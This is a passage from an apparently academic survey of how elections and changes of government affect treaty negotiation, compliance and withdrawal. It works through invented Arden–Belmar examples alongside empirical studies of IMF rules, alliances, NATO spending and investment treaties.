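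When voters do pay attention, the result depends on who governs Arden. A friendly government and Belmar both want to keep the hostile party out of office. They sign every deal that offers a joint gain, and if the election is close enough, they may sign one that causes a joint loss. Belmar may also offer the friendly government more than it requires to sign, to help it win.

A hostile government has the opposite problem, because a good deal makes voters feel safe entrusting it to the friendly party. If an election is near, a hostile government may refuse terms that would benefit both countries. When it does sign, Belmar gives it only enough to make signing worthwhile, though this is still more than a friendly government would get.

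The model also casts doubt on the Schelling conjecture, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, that a negotiator gets better terms when tough opponents at home must approve the deal. If Arden's opposition becomes more extreme, it may become less likely to win, and Belmar then has less reason to offer the friendly government concessions to keep the opposition out of office.

### Britain in 1974 and Greece in 2015

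A Conservative government took Britain into the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, in 1973. The Labour Party objected to the terms and promised in its February 1974 manifesto to seek "a fundamental re-negotiation". It took office that year, reopened the talks and won concessions in return for keeping Britain in. Voters endorsed membership by about two to one in a 1975 referendum. As the model would suggest, a hostile successor got better terms by putting membership in doubt, and the agreement survived the change of government because the other members were willing to alter it.

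The Conservatives, who had favoured joining, won Britain's next large concession. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher secured a rebate of two-thirds of Britain's budget contribution, reportedly only after threatening to withhold the whole payment. Her leverage came from a believable threat, which is more likely after a change of party but does not always require one.

Greece is a harder case. In 2010 the centre-left PASOK government, with a majority of fewer than ten seats, accepted emergency loans and the austerity that European lenders and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demanded. At the next election PASOK lost 119 seats, and Syriza, a radical left party opposed to the terms, came second. Syriza won power in January 2015 and reopened negotiations, which nearly ended with Greece leaving the euro. The early events fit the model well, since harsh terms for a friendly government helped a hostile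 one replace it.

But Syriza did not get better terms, and it accepted a new austerity programme that summer. It still won the most seats in the next election. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that the failure may have helped it, since voters with a good deal already secured would have had less need for a tough negotiator. A simpler explanation for the failure to get better terms is that Syriza disliked the bailout but was not willing to leave the euro, and lenders who saw this had little reason to give way.

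Buisseret and Bernhardt also cite a wider study of IMF loans, Rickard and Caraway's *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections* (2014). It found that the Fund demanded milder labour-market reforms when it negotiated within six months of an election. This fits the prediction that outsiders concede more to friendly governments as a vote approaches, though the Fund may also ease its demands to avoid provoking protests before the vote.

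### Hawks, doves and what voters reward

Buisseret and Bernhardt's voters look ahead and ask which party would bargain better. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) compares these voters with voters who look back and judge what the incumbent has delivered.

In their example, a foreign power can ask for a moderate concession or a heavy one. After subtracting the loss from the concession, a dovish leader gains 0.39 from the moderate deal and 0.06 from the heavy one. A hawk gains 0.14 from the moderate deal but loses 0.19 from the heavy one. A hawk who inherits the heavy deal can therefore bargain the concession down to nothing by threatening to leave. Neither leader would leave the moderate deal.

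The moderate deal is worth 0.56 to the foreign power in each period. The heavy deal is worth 0.89 per period, but falls to nothing once a hawk renegotiates it. If the foreign power counts both periods equally and the deal does not influence the vote, the heavy deal is better only if the dove has more than a 25% chance of re-election. Below that chance, a self-interested foreign power asks for the moderate deal, which either party would keep.

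The electoral effects are less reassuring. If voters look ahead, a hawkish incumbent who signs the moderate deal loses her electoral advantage over the dove, who would keep it just as well. She may refuse it, or even sign the heavy deal because voters know that only she could reopen it, though Melnick and Smith think this last outcome is unlikely in practice. If voters look back and like the deal, they reward whoever signed it. Buisseret and Bernhardt found that even when voters behave this way, a hostile government can fail to reach an agreement if the issue is important enough and the parties are far enough apart. The foreign power then holds back because a generous deal would help re-elect a government it dislikes.

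A government that is willing to leave an agreement gets better terms only if its partner would rather concede more than lose the agreement. Donald Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, promising a more comprehensive one, but Iran did not agree to one. Melnick and Smith argue that the American withdrawal strengthened Iran's hardliners, who won the presidency in 2021.

### Fighting before the successor arrives

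Belmar can try to influence Arden's election with a generous offer. In Wolford's model, Belmar may instead fight to secure a settlement before a hawk takes over.

Suppose Arden and Belmar are dividing the port from the earlier example, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, with war costing each side 1. Fighting now, with a 70% chance of victory, is again worth 6 to Belmar. Its chance would fall to 30% against the hawk who may replace Arden's present leader. If Belmar waits, the most it can hope for is all of this year's revenue, and then a settlement that gives Arden only what Arden could expect from war. That settlement is worth 8 to Belmar if the present leader survives or 4 if the hawk wins. With q as the hawk's chance of winning, waiting is worth at most

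1 + 0.9 × (8(1 − q) + 4q) = 8.2 − 3.6q.

Belmar attacks if q is above about 61%. This assumes that a war would settle the matter for good, while the hawk could reopen any peaceful bargain. In an earlier model, Wolford (2012) also assumed that a leader who wins a larger share from a foreign state is more likely to keep office. Buisseret and Bernhardt find the same for friendly governments, but in their model, hostile governments lose votes by winning a larger share.

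### Where the assumptions may fail

All these models assume that voters and foreign governments know roughly what each party wants. Battaglini and Harstad relax this a little by letting the cost of compliance rise in a recession and fall in a boom. A weak treaty then becomes one that Green is merely more likely to keep than its rival, and the two parties still prefer very different sanctions even when their views are almost the same. Voters still know which party is greener, but in practice campaign promises can mislead. Ronald Reagan attacked SALT II as a candidate and then observed its limits for years. A foreign government that believed such a candidate might make large, unnecessary concessions to his opponent.

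Most of the results also depend on there being two parties. Buisseret and Bernhardt tried a version in which voters can choose a government with any view between two extremes. Larger concessions from Belmar then help a friendly incumbent only up to a point. Suppose the cap costs the incumbent 5, will probably cost the median voter about 4, and is worth 10 to Belmar. If Belmar concedes 9, it still gains 1, and voters want a government whose cost is 4 + 1 = 5, the same as the incumbent's. If Belmar concedes more than 9, voters want a government friendlier than the incumbent, who starts to lose votes by getting a better deal.

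The foreign government in these models never faces an election. Buisseret and Bernhardt regard this as the most pressing gap, and suspect that European governments took a harder line with Greece in 2015 because their own voters were losing patience. If Belmar's government also has to win an election, it may be unable to offer the generous terms that would keep Arden's friendly party in office.

Battaglini and Harstad's results depend most of all on the sanction being certain. They point out that the Montreal Protocol allowed trade sanctions, but permission to punish is weaker than a commitment to do it, and restricting trade would hurt Belmar too. Suppose Arden's parties and voters think there is a 60% chance that Belmar will impose the agreed sanction of 8. They will treat it as a sanction of 4.8. Green would still clean up and Brown would not, so the treaty would be weak and favour Green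 despite its large written sanction. To make a Brown government comply, Belmar would need a written sanction of at least 11.7. If imposing a larger sanction also hurts Belmar more, Arden will be even less inclined to believe that Belmar would do it.

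## The institutional account: domestic constraints and treaties meant to bind successors

If Arden's politicians doubt that Belmar would ever impose its threatened sanction, the pressure to keep an agreement must come from elsewhere. According to the institutional account, it comes from within Arden, from the legislature, courts, statutes and organised interests that the new president inherits along with the missile cap.

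### Elections and reliable promises

Critics have long argued that democracies make unreliable partners because public opinion changes and leaders have to follow it. Arithmetic seems to support them. Suppose a party opposed to the cap has a 30% chance of winning any given election. With a vote every four years, the chance that it wins at least one of the five elections in twenty years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A dictatorship that changes its ruler once in that time, with the same 30% chance of a hostile successor, looks much safer.

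Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, answered that liberal democracies have values and institutions that should help them sustain commitments. Lisa Martin, in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), emphasised how legislatures might do this. A government that needs a vote on an agreement learns early what its critics will accept, and can drop or rewrite terms they would later obstruct. Martin found that European Union countries whose parliaments had a firm role in European policy were better at carrying out the resulting rules.

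Winning such a vote also uses political capital, so a government that seeks one shows foreign partners that it is serious. Ginsburg makes this point in *Locking in Democracy* (2006), drawing partly on Martin. But the signal is mainly about whether the government that signs will comply. If Arden's legislature approves the cap by 51 votes to 49 on party lines, Belmar learns that the president cares about the cap and that the opposition is united against it. Belmar would learn much more about the next government from a vote of 80 to 20.

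Once Arden's legislature has passed a law ordering the army to scrap missiles, a new president needs another law to reverse it, and the courts can enforce the first one until then. Companies that have won contracts to dismantle missiles will lobby against a reversal. In *Reliable Partners* (2003), Charles Lipson added that foreigners have more warning of a change in a democracy because they can follow its debates and polls.

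Obstacles like these can save an agreement. In the repeated game, the cap failed if a hostile government had a 50% chance of taking power each year, but survived if the chance was 30%. Suppose the chance is 50%, but a hostile government also needs the legislature's approval to leave and gets it 60% of the time. The yearly risk of exit is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the agreement survives.

Brett Ashley Leeds pointed out in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) that constraints on democratic leaders make their promises more believable but also make it harder to adapt when circumstances change. For example, a legislature that can stop Arden from leaving the treaty can also reject a lighter cap, even though both countries might prefer that to no cap at all.

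Domestic constraints also tend to restrict joining a treaty more than leaving it. Ginsburg reported that fewer than 20% of 295 national constitutions mentioned leaving treaties. U.S. presidents have unilaterally ended treaties that they could not have made without the Senate. A government hostile to a treaty may not even need to leave it. Nzelibe (2011), in *Strategic Globalization*, observed that such a government can carry out the treaty less rigorously, which no exit rule prevents.

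### Whose votes count

Elections make governments more responsive to citizens, but some citizens lose from an agreement. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) builds a model on this point to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found democracies more cooperative on trade and the environment, while others found them less likely to comply with GATT rulings or with an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions.

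In Dai's model, groups that gain from compliance and groups that lose from it both try to influence the government. Their influence depends on their *electoral leverage*, or how much their support matters to the government's survival, and on how well informed they are about what it does.

Suppose a trade agreement requires Arden to cut its steel tariff. Compliance would cost steelworkers 8 and save steel buyers 12. The two groups have equal leverage, but every steelworker notices the tariff and only one buyer in five does. Steelworkers therefore exert pressure of 8 and buyers 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which leaves a net pressure of 5.6 to break the agreement. If Arden's leader personally values compliance at 1, an elected leader who feels all of that pressure will break the agreement, while a dictator who feels only a tenth of it, 0.56, will comply.

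Suppose a trade association publicises the tariff, so that four buyers in five notice it. The buyers' pressure rises to 9.6, which exceeds the steelworkers' 8. Both kinds of leader now comply, and the elected one has more reason to, because elections strengthen whichever side already has more influence.

This is discouraging for the missile cap. Arms makers and supporters of the ally would lose a lot from it, while the benefit, a lower risk of war, is spread thinly over the whole population. Better information would not help much either, because everyone already knows about the exit, which Arden's new president announced during the campaign. The outcome depends on leverage.

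### Signing because one expects to lose

In the missile example, the risk of a hostile successor makes an agreement less valuable. With *lock-in*, a government signs because of that risk, using the agreement to make it harder for a successor to reverse a policy.

Imagine that one of Arden's provinces speaks Belmar's language. The government wants to protect the province's schools, which the opposition would close. While it holds office, an ordinary law is enough. A treaty letting Belmar complain to an international court would cost the government 2 in lost freedom to change its own policy, but would give the schools a 60% chance of surviving a hostile successor. If the government values that survival at 10 and has a chance q of losing power, the treaty is worth

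0.6 × 10 × q − 2 = 6q − 2.

It signs if q is above one third. A government confident of re-election would not bother.

Ginsburg describes three ways such a treaty can work. Foreign monitors can tell citizens about breaches they would otherwise miss. Other countries can penalize a breach. Or the government can hand the decision to outsiders, much as Argentina did when it tied its currency to the dollar, giving up control of its monetary policy.

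One of Ginsburg's examples, South Tyrol, closely resembles the invented province. In 1946 Italy promised Austria equality and autonomy for the region's German speakers, whom Mussolini had tried to assimilate. Austria could complain on their behalf, and did so at the United Nations in 1960. Italy granted the region wider autonomy in 1972. The treaty had a committed foreign partner, which many lock-in treaties lack. After the First World War, Poland and other new states promised outside powers to protect their minorities, partly to reassure the minorities themselves. But in 1934 Poland announced that it would no longer cooperate with international supervision of its promise.

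Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) uses lock-in to explain which governments wanted binding enforcement of the European Convention on Human Rights. The main support came from new democracies such as Italy, while Britain and other established democracies resisted it alongside undemocratic governments. In terms of the school example, a new democracy has a policy to protect and good reason to fear that a successor will undo it. An established democracy sees little chance of a tyrannical successor, so q is too low to justify the loss of freedom, and a dictator would be restricting only himself.

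This is better evidence about why governments sign than about what happens afterwards. Greece's military rulers, who seized power in 1967, took the country out of the convention in 1969 when other members moved against them over torture. The convention had exposed the regime to investigation and isolation but had not prevented the abuses. Greece returned in 1974, after the regime collapsed.

The International Criminal Court, which can try individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, attracts a different mix of members. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010), Beth Simmons and Allison Danner found that the states most ready to join included both those with little to fear from the court and undemocratic countries with recent civil wars, which had a great deal to fear. They argued that governments in the second group joined to make their promises of restraint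 believable to opponents at home. Such a government worries about its own future temptations as much as its successor's, so this is partly a problem of time inconsistency.

The Philippines shows how membership in the International Criminal Court can constrain a later leader even after the country withdraws. It joined the court in 2011. Rodrigo Duterte, elected president in 2016, withdrew the country in 2019 while the court was examining killings in his campaign against drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal, and in March 2025 the Philippines arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. The treaty made the arrest possible, but it also took another change of government, since Duterte had left office by then and had fallen out with the new president.

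### Writing treaties into constitutions

Constitutions can also help lock in treaties by giving them force in domestic law. If a treaty ranks above statutes, a later legislature cannot escape it simply by passing a conflicting law. Ginsburg expected new democracies to want this most, because they have no record of keeping promises and their citizens may doubt that the regime will last. He compared 181 constitutions, nearly all those then in force, by the circumstances in which countries wrote them.

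| When the country wrote its constitution | Number | Average number of bodies involved in making a treaty | Courts can review treaties | Treaties rank above statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under continuing autocracy | 71 | 1.90 | 21% | 14% |
| During a move from autocracy to democracy | 58 | 2.76 | 50% | 50% |
| Under established democracy | 52 | 1.63 | 17% | 17% |

The differences are large and in the direction Ginsburg predicted. They are simple averages, however, and fashion might also explain them, because many countries became democracies in the late twentieth century, when international law may have been popular among constitution writers. In *Commitment and Diffusion*, Ginsburg, Chernykh and Elkins (2008) tested the two explanations against each other and concluded that adopting international law helps democracies lock in policies and build trust.

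Membership of international organisations shows a similar pattern. *Democratization and International Organizations* (Mansfield and Pevehouse, 2006) found that becoming more democratic led countries to join between 1965 and 2000. The paper attributes this to leaders wanting their reforms to look credible, though some may mainly have wanted trade or aid.

### Parties that bind their rivals

Parties in secure democracies may also want to protect ordinary policies from their rivals. Nzelibe argues that a right-leaning government may sign a trade agreement partly to stop a future left-leaning one from rewarding trade unions with tariffs. A left-leaning government may sign a human rights treaty for similar reasons.

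The opposition can usually see that such a treaty is meant to bind future governments. After the Second World War, Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats in the United States blocked human rights treaties that President Truman favoured. They expected to be clear losers, and the treaties offered them nothing in return. Some also tried to amend the Constitution to make treaties harder to approve.

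Supporters of NAFTA had more to offer, including side agreements in 1993 that benefited some Democratic constituencies. These benefits and the party's growing pro-business wing weakened opposition from its labour supporters. Nzelibe concludes that a treaty with winners and losers at home usually survives several changes of government only if some important members of the other party gain from it. The gains need only be large enough to make that party reluctant to leave, even if they would not have led it to propose the treaty.

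This advice applies well to the missile cap. Arden's first president could have put the contracts for dismantling missiles in opposition districts, or paired the cap with a promise of aid to the ally. Either step would have made the agreement more expensive. It would also have made the agreement less useful against the opposition, which is a drawback for a president who hopes to win votes by signing something the other party cannot accept.

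### Whether one majority may bind the next

The obvious objection to lock-in is that it is undemocratic. A treaty signed by the party that voters dismissed can obstruct a policy change promised by the party they elected, even though the old majority had no better right to govern than the new one. If foreign judges or officials enforce the treaty, voters cannot remove them.

Ginsburg replies that this "democratic deficit" may be useful if it protects policies that democracies have chosen. The reply is strongest for treaties that keep later elections fair. A treaty against jailing opposition politicians leaves the new majority free to choose almost any policy and gives today's losers a chance to win next time. A missile cap or tariff limit doesn't protect democracy in this way, and the new majority may have better judgement about missiles than the old one.

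Domestic constitutions offer a partial comparison. Ginsburg and Versteeg found in *The Constitutionalization of Democracy* that countries with more constitutional rules about democracy tended to be more democratic. They also warned that some entrenched rules can undermine democracy, especially where the military has a major role in politics. An outgoing elite can entrench its own privileges as easily as citizens' rights.

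The missile cap can be defended on different grounds, because Belmar scrapped 200 missiles in return, which makes Arden's new voters safer. If Arden rebuilds its own missiles before Belmar can replace those it scrapped, Arden keeps the benefit of the bargain without honouring its side. This argument gives little support to the school treaty, in which Belmar gave up nothing comparable. It therefore often applies least to the treaties that governments sign mainly to bind their successors.

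Making exit slow but possible is a compromise that lets a new majority get its way and gives Belmar time to prepare. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, whom Ginsburg cites on ordinary legislation, argue that repealing an entrenched law should require the same majority as passing it. The same rule for treaties would stop a government from using a bare majority to sign something that only two-thirds of a later legislature could undo.

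### What voters punish

Many theories of democratic reliability depend on *audience costs*, the support a leader loses at home by going back on a public commitment. But voters angry about a broken treaty may object to the broken promise or just to the new policy. Only objections to the broken promise give a treaty extra protection, because voters who want its policy would oppose a reversal even if no treaty existed.

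*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) used a randomised survey experiment on trade to separate the two motives. It told some people, but not others, that a leader's trade policy broke an international agreement, and compared how the two groups judged the policy. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little to the news. Only those with no opinion on trade judged the policy noticeably differently.

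Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran four experiments in the United States that dealt directly with withdrawal (*Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, 2024). Two, held just before the 2020 election, used about 1,800 attentive respondents. When asked about organisations that sometimes fall short, 65% preferred to stay in and 35% to withdraw. Each respondent then saw four pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, whose policies and personal details varied at random, and chose one candidate from each pair.

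Favouring withdrawal gained a candidate about 5 percentage points among Republicans but lost 6 to 10 among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. The overall effect was negative or too small to distinguish from zero, depending on the version of the experiment. For comparison, candidates who wanted a stronger government role in the economy did about 8 points better than those who wanted none.

The other two experiments tested whether leaders can win support for an exit by giving reasons for it. In the first, carried out after the 2018 midterm elections, 862 people read about an economic organisation that had disappointed the United States. Some also read a sentence in which analysts said that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Among the 479 attentive respondents, 25% of those who read this sentence supported withdrawal, compared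 with 12% of those who did not.

In the second, a candidate boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Some respondents also read that these bodies did not advance American interests. Reading this raised their stated likelihood of voting for the candidate by 0.16 on a four-point scale, in a sample of 1,854 attentive respondents. The effect was clear among independents but not among Democrats or Republicans.

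Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested a deliberately weak reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. It raised the likelihood of voting for the candidate by 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from 0.16, so a weak reason may win almost as many votes as a good one. The weak reason did worse when respondents judged what the candidate had achieved for them personally.

These effects are small, were measured on hypothetical candidates, and mostly concern open withdrawal rather than secret cheating. Even so, they suggest that Belmar can't count on Arden's voters to deter the president from leaving. If 30% of Arden's voters are independents and 5% of them desert the president over the exit, the president loses 1.5% of the electorate. That could decide a close election, but a plausible appeal to the national interest may win back some of those independents, and the president's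 own supporters already wanted to leave.

Audience costs could even work against the treaty. Arden's president promised voters an exit, while a defeated rival made the promise to Belmar, so staying in the cap would break the president's own word. Chaudoin's result suggests that voters without firm opinions are the most likely to care about a broken agreement, but few such voters may remain after an election fought over the cap.

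## Whether changes of government lead to breach or withdrawal

The models of elections and domestic institutions give Belmar reasons both to fear and to trust Arden's new government, but they don't show how likely it is to break or leave an agreement. Political scientists have turned to the historical record to estimate that. They broadly agree that states rarely leave international organisations, but disagree about whether a change of government makes breach or withdrawal much more likely.

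### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year across 198 countries and 534 organisations, and the number has not risen in recent years. News coverage gives a different impression partly because it reports threats, and states carry out only about one threat in ten. Announcements can also mislead. In January 2026 the United States said it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful were formal organisations that it belonged to.

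States rarely leave intergovernmental organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. According to Weyrauch's *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (2021), the statistical models they published in 2019 used between about 150,000 and 420,000 observations, each of them one state's membership of one organisation in one year. On the largest sample, that is roughly one withdrawal for every 2,000 years of membership. At that rate, a country that belonged to 60 organisations would leave one about every 33 years.

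States leave treaties more often than they leave organisations, though there are also far more treaties to leave. Weyrauch cites Helfer's finding that between 1975 and 2004 a state left a multilateral agreement about once every ten days, which is ten times the rate for organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the INF Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran. Arden's missile cap would not appear in either count because it has only two parties.

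### How often allies keep their word

A state can also stay in an agreement but fail to meet its obligations. Alliances provide the best evidence, because a war shows whether an ally will keep a burdensome promise it made years before.

Two studies from the 1980s found that states honoured alliances in only 27% and 23% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties more closely. Many required only neutrality or consultation, or applied only to a particular enemy or region, so an ally that stayed out of a war might have kept its word. They found that allies did what they had promised 74.5% of the time. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, reported a rate of about 75% for 1816 to 1944.

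Later studies found lower rates of fulfilment. In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of 50%, with a sharp drop after 1945. The rate for defence pacts alone was 41%. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) put the rate over two centuries at about two-thirds. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of several states, but attributed it to a small number of closely related cases.

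All these figures may understate how reliable alliances are. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, points out that they cover only alliances tested by war, which leaves out those that deter attack. Suppose 80 alliances would hold 90% of the time and 20 would hold 30% of the time, for an average of 78%. If enemies can partly tell them apart and attack 8 of the more reliable alliances and 12 of the less reliable ones, a researcher would record allies honouring only about 54% of their commitments.

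The findings also depend on how support is defined. Storm notes that one dataset implies that the United States did not honour a single alliance commitment after 1945, although most of its alliances survived. The dataset counts an ally as reliable only if it joins the war, so military help short of fighting is not counted.

The causes of failure matter more to Belmar than the average rate. Leeds reasoned that alliances are hard to form, so leaders seldom form ones they expect to break. Most violations should therefore come from states that lose little by breaking their word, or result from changes since the alliance began. The data supported both predictions. Non-democracies, major powers, and states whose power or way of making policy had changed violated alliances more often. Such violations are failures of ex post compliance, the same kind of failure that threatens the missile cap. But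 a change in how a state makes policy, such as a military takeover, is usually a much bigger event than Arden's election.

### Treaties as filters and treaties as restraints

Downs and colleagues objected that states may comply with shallow treaties simply because they would have acted the same way without them. A later dispute over an IMF rule turned this objection into a statistical question.

Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Members could put off accepting this rule, but could not go back once they had accepted it. Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, even after allowing for their economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment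 itself influenced governments.

Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the treaty might separate willing states from unwilling ones. Suppose governments that like free payments restrict them in 10% of years, governments that dislike them do so in 60%, and Article VIII has no effect on either. If only the willing governments accept the rule, a researcher will see restrictions in 10% of years among those bound by it and 60% among the rest, and may wrongly attribute the difference of 50 percentage points to the rule.

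Researchers can allow for differences they can measure, such as trade or economic growth, but a government's private enthusiasm for open markets is hard to measure. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to accept Article VIII together with the later decision to restrict payments, and allowed the same unmeasured causes to influence both. In this model, accepting Article VIII did little by itself to stop governments from restricting payments.

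Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also argued that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions about unmeasured causes. They compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. But that comparison can match countries only on factors researchers have measured, which was von Stein's original complaint. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons called the available remedies for this problem "highly imperfect".

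The review also links screening to what a government must give up to join a treaty, and constraint to what it would lose by breaking the treaty. Arden's successor did not have to give up anything to join, so only the losses it would face for a breach can hold it to the cap.

### Why a change of government is a useful test

A change of government helps to separate screening from constraint because the country's signature stays in place while its government's preferences change. Suppose a party hostile to free payments wins power in a country that has accepted Article VIII. If the rule only screened, the new government should restrict payments in 60% of years, as hostile governments do elsewhere. If the rule constrains, the government should restrict them less often, perhaps in 35% of years.

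Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, applied this idea to Article VIII. They argued that earlier statistical work had left out an important change in what a country wants, a shift in the party orientation of its executive. They matched cases under Article VIII with similar cases outside it using a genetic algorithm, a computer search that tries many ways of weighting the background characteristics, keeps the best and varies them until the two groups are as alike as possible.

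They found that a shift from right to left weakened the effect of Article VIII but did not remove it. In the invented example, this corresponds to a rate between 10% and 60%. Part of the good record under Article VIII therefore came from governments that agreed with it, which supports von Stein. But left-wing governments that inherited the rule still behaved differently from similar governments not bound by it, which supports Simmons.

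This is the most direct evidence that a treaty can restrain a successor with different aims, but it isn't conclusive. A country may have accepted Article VIII because it had powerful exporters and an independent central bank, which would also restrain a left-wing successor. Its government may also have signed because it expected to lose the next election and wanted to lock in its policy. The prospect of a hostile government would then be one reason for the treaty, so that government's arrival would not be an independent test of the treaty's effect.

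Party labels are also a rough measure of whether a government objects to an agreement. Some left-wing governments do not object to free payments, so including them would overstate how well the rule holds against governments that do. Arden's new president objects to the missile cap by name, which is a harder test for an agreement than a general move from right to left.

### Alliances that end early

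Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 to see whether a state was more likely to end one before its scheduled date when a new leader drew support from different groups in society, such as labour in place of business. This measure is closer to the definition of turnover that matters here than a count of every new leader, since a leader with the same supporters as the last one probably wants much the same things.

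Leeds and colleagues found that a change in the leader's supporters made early termination of an agreement more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies. They concluded that democratic institutions moderate the effect of such a change, as the institutional account would predict. This is good news for Belmar if Arden is a democracy, and it goes against the old complaint that frequent elections make democracies unreliable.

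Other explanations fit the same result. A change of supporters in a dictatorship often comes with a coup or revolution, which may reverse the country's whole foreign policy. The Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, led to withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East. An election that replaces a conservative government with a social democratic one is a much smaller change. In many democracies both main parties also support the country's alliances, so a new leader would want to stay in them even without institutional constraints.

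Early termination, the outcome Leeds and colleagues studied, also leaves out some ways of abandoning an ally. A new government that dislikes an alliance with two years left to run can let it expire, or remain a member but do less for its ally.

The political scientists Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler doubt that domestic institutions explain an ally's reliability at all. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, they argue that reliability depends on a state's strategic environment and its opportunities to renege. On this view, democracies look like reliable allies mainly because many of them have little reason or chance to break their promises.

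### Falling short without leaving

At a 2014 summit in Wales, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2% of national income on defence within ten years. Blum and Potrafke (2019), in *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?*, compared members' military spending between 2010 and 2018. Among countries still below the target, those that had a large change of government after the summit, for example from right to left, increased spending relative to national income more slowly than the others.

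A modest slowdown adds up over ten years. A country that began at 1.2% of national income would have to raise that share by about 5.2% a year to reach 2% on time. If a new government raised it by only 3% a year, the country would end the decade at about 1.6% without having withdrawn from the agreement or missed a yearly deadline.

The study's data end in 2018, when no member was yet late, so they measure progress towards the target more than compliance with it. They cover only four years after the pledge and fewer than thirty countries, not all of which changed government. The target was also a political commitment with no penalty for missing it, so the study is weak evidence about binding treaties.

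A left-wing government might well have spent less on defence even without the pledge. Blum and Potrafke compare governments that were all subject to the target, so their result shows that turnover affected performance, but not how much lower spending would have been without the pledge. The same limit applies to Leeds and colleagues' study of alliances. Only a comparison with states outside the agreement, like Grieco and colleagues', can show whether the agreement restrained the new government.

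### Who signed as well as who inherits

How much a new government dislikes an agreement depends partly on its terms, which depend on who negotiated them. *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash?* (McWarda and Park, 2025) studies this in bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties usually let a foreign company take the host government to arbitration. Many developing countries signed them around the turn of the century, and some have since tried to withdraw.

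McWarda and Park used data from 1980 to 2020 on which treaties developing countries formed, what the treaties required and when countries left. Left-wing parties were reluctant to sign, which gave them an advantage in negotiations, and the few treaties they signed had less strict obligations. Right-wing parties accepted stricter terms, which McWarda and Park interpret as an attempt to lock in pro-business policies. Countries stayed satisfied for longer with the treaties the left signed.

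To see why, suppose a left-wing government will tolerate obligations up to a strictness of 3 and a right-wing government up to 8. If the right signs a treaty at 7, the next left-wing government will want to leave. If the left signs at 3, both parties will tolerate the treaty. The result also agrees with Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, in which a government hostile to a deal, if it signs at all, gets better terms than a friendly one.

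The comparison has its own selection problem. Left-wing governments refused most investment treaties, so the few they accepted may have involved unusually accommodating partners or few foreign investors likely to sue. Those treaties might have caused little trouble whoever had signed them. Still, the study identifies a risk that a count of elections would not show. The most fragile treaties, such as Arden's cap, are those that an enthusiastic government signed on strict terms and a sceptical government then inherited.

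### The case for geopolitics

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that a state usually withdraws from an organisation as a last attempt to change it, after votes, funding and diplomacy have failed. They find that a state is more likely to leave if it is a *preference outlier*, meaning that its policies have moved away from those of the other members, because it is then more likely to be dissatisfied and less able to win a vote. A state whose power is declining is also more likely to leave, because it has more leverage now than it will have later, while a rising state has reason to wait.

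They found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism. Their historical test covered 1975 to 2014 and measured nationalism in the executive, the wider government and the opposition. Nationalist governments are common and withdrawals are rare, so most nationalist governments do not withdraw from any organisation. The 2019 analysis also took account of changes in a government's left–right orientation, but these were not among the main factors it linked to withdrawal. The main factors were divergence from other members and *contagion*, in which one state's exit leads to others, followed by how democratic the country and the organisation were.

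A general measure of change between left and right could easily miss an effect, because isolationist parties tend to be on the right in the United States and Europe but on the left in Latin America. If moves to the right make withdrawal more likely in some countries and less likely in others, the average may be close to zero. The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi objected to the nationalism measure because it relies on party platforms, and a leader may be more nationalist than the party. Choi found that nationalism did matter.

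Studies also disagree on whether states are more likely to leave organisations that have more authority over them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that one study found more withdrawals from such organisations and another found no relationship. Their own tests also found none. If they are right, Belmar need not worry much that strict enforcement will itself drive Arden out, though their findings concern organisations rather than arms treaties.

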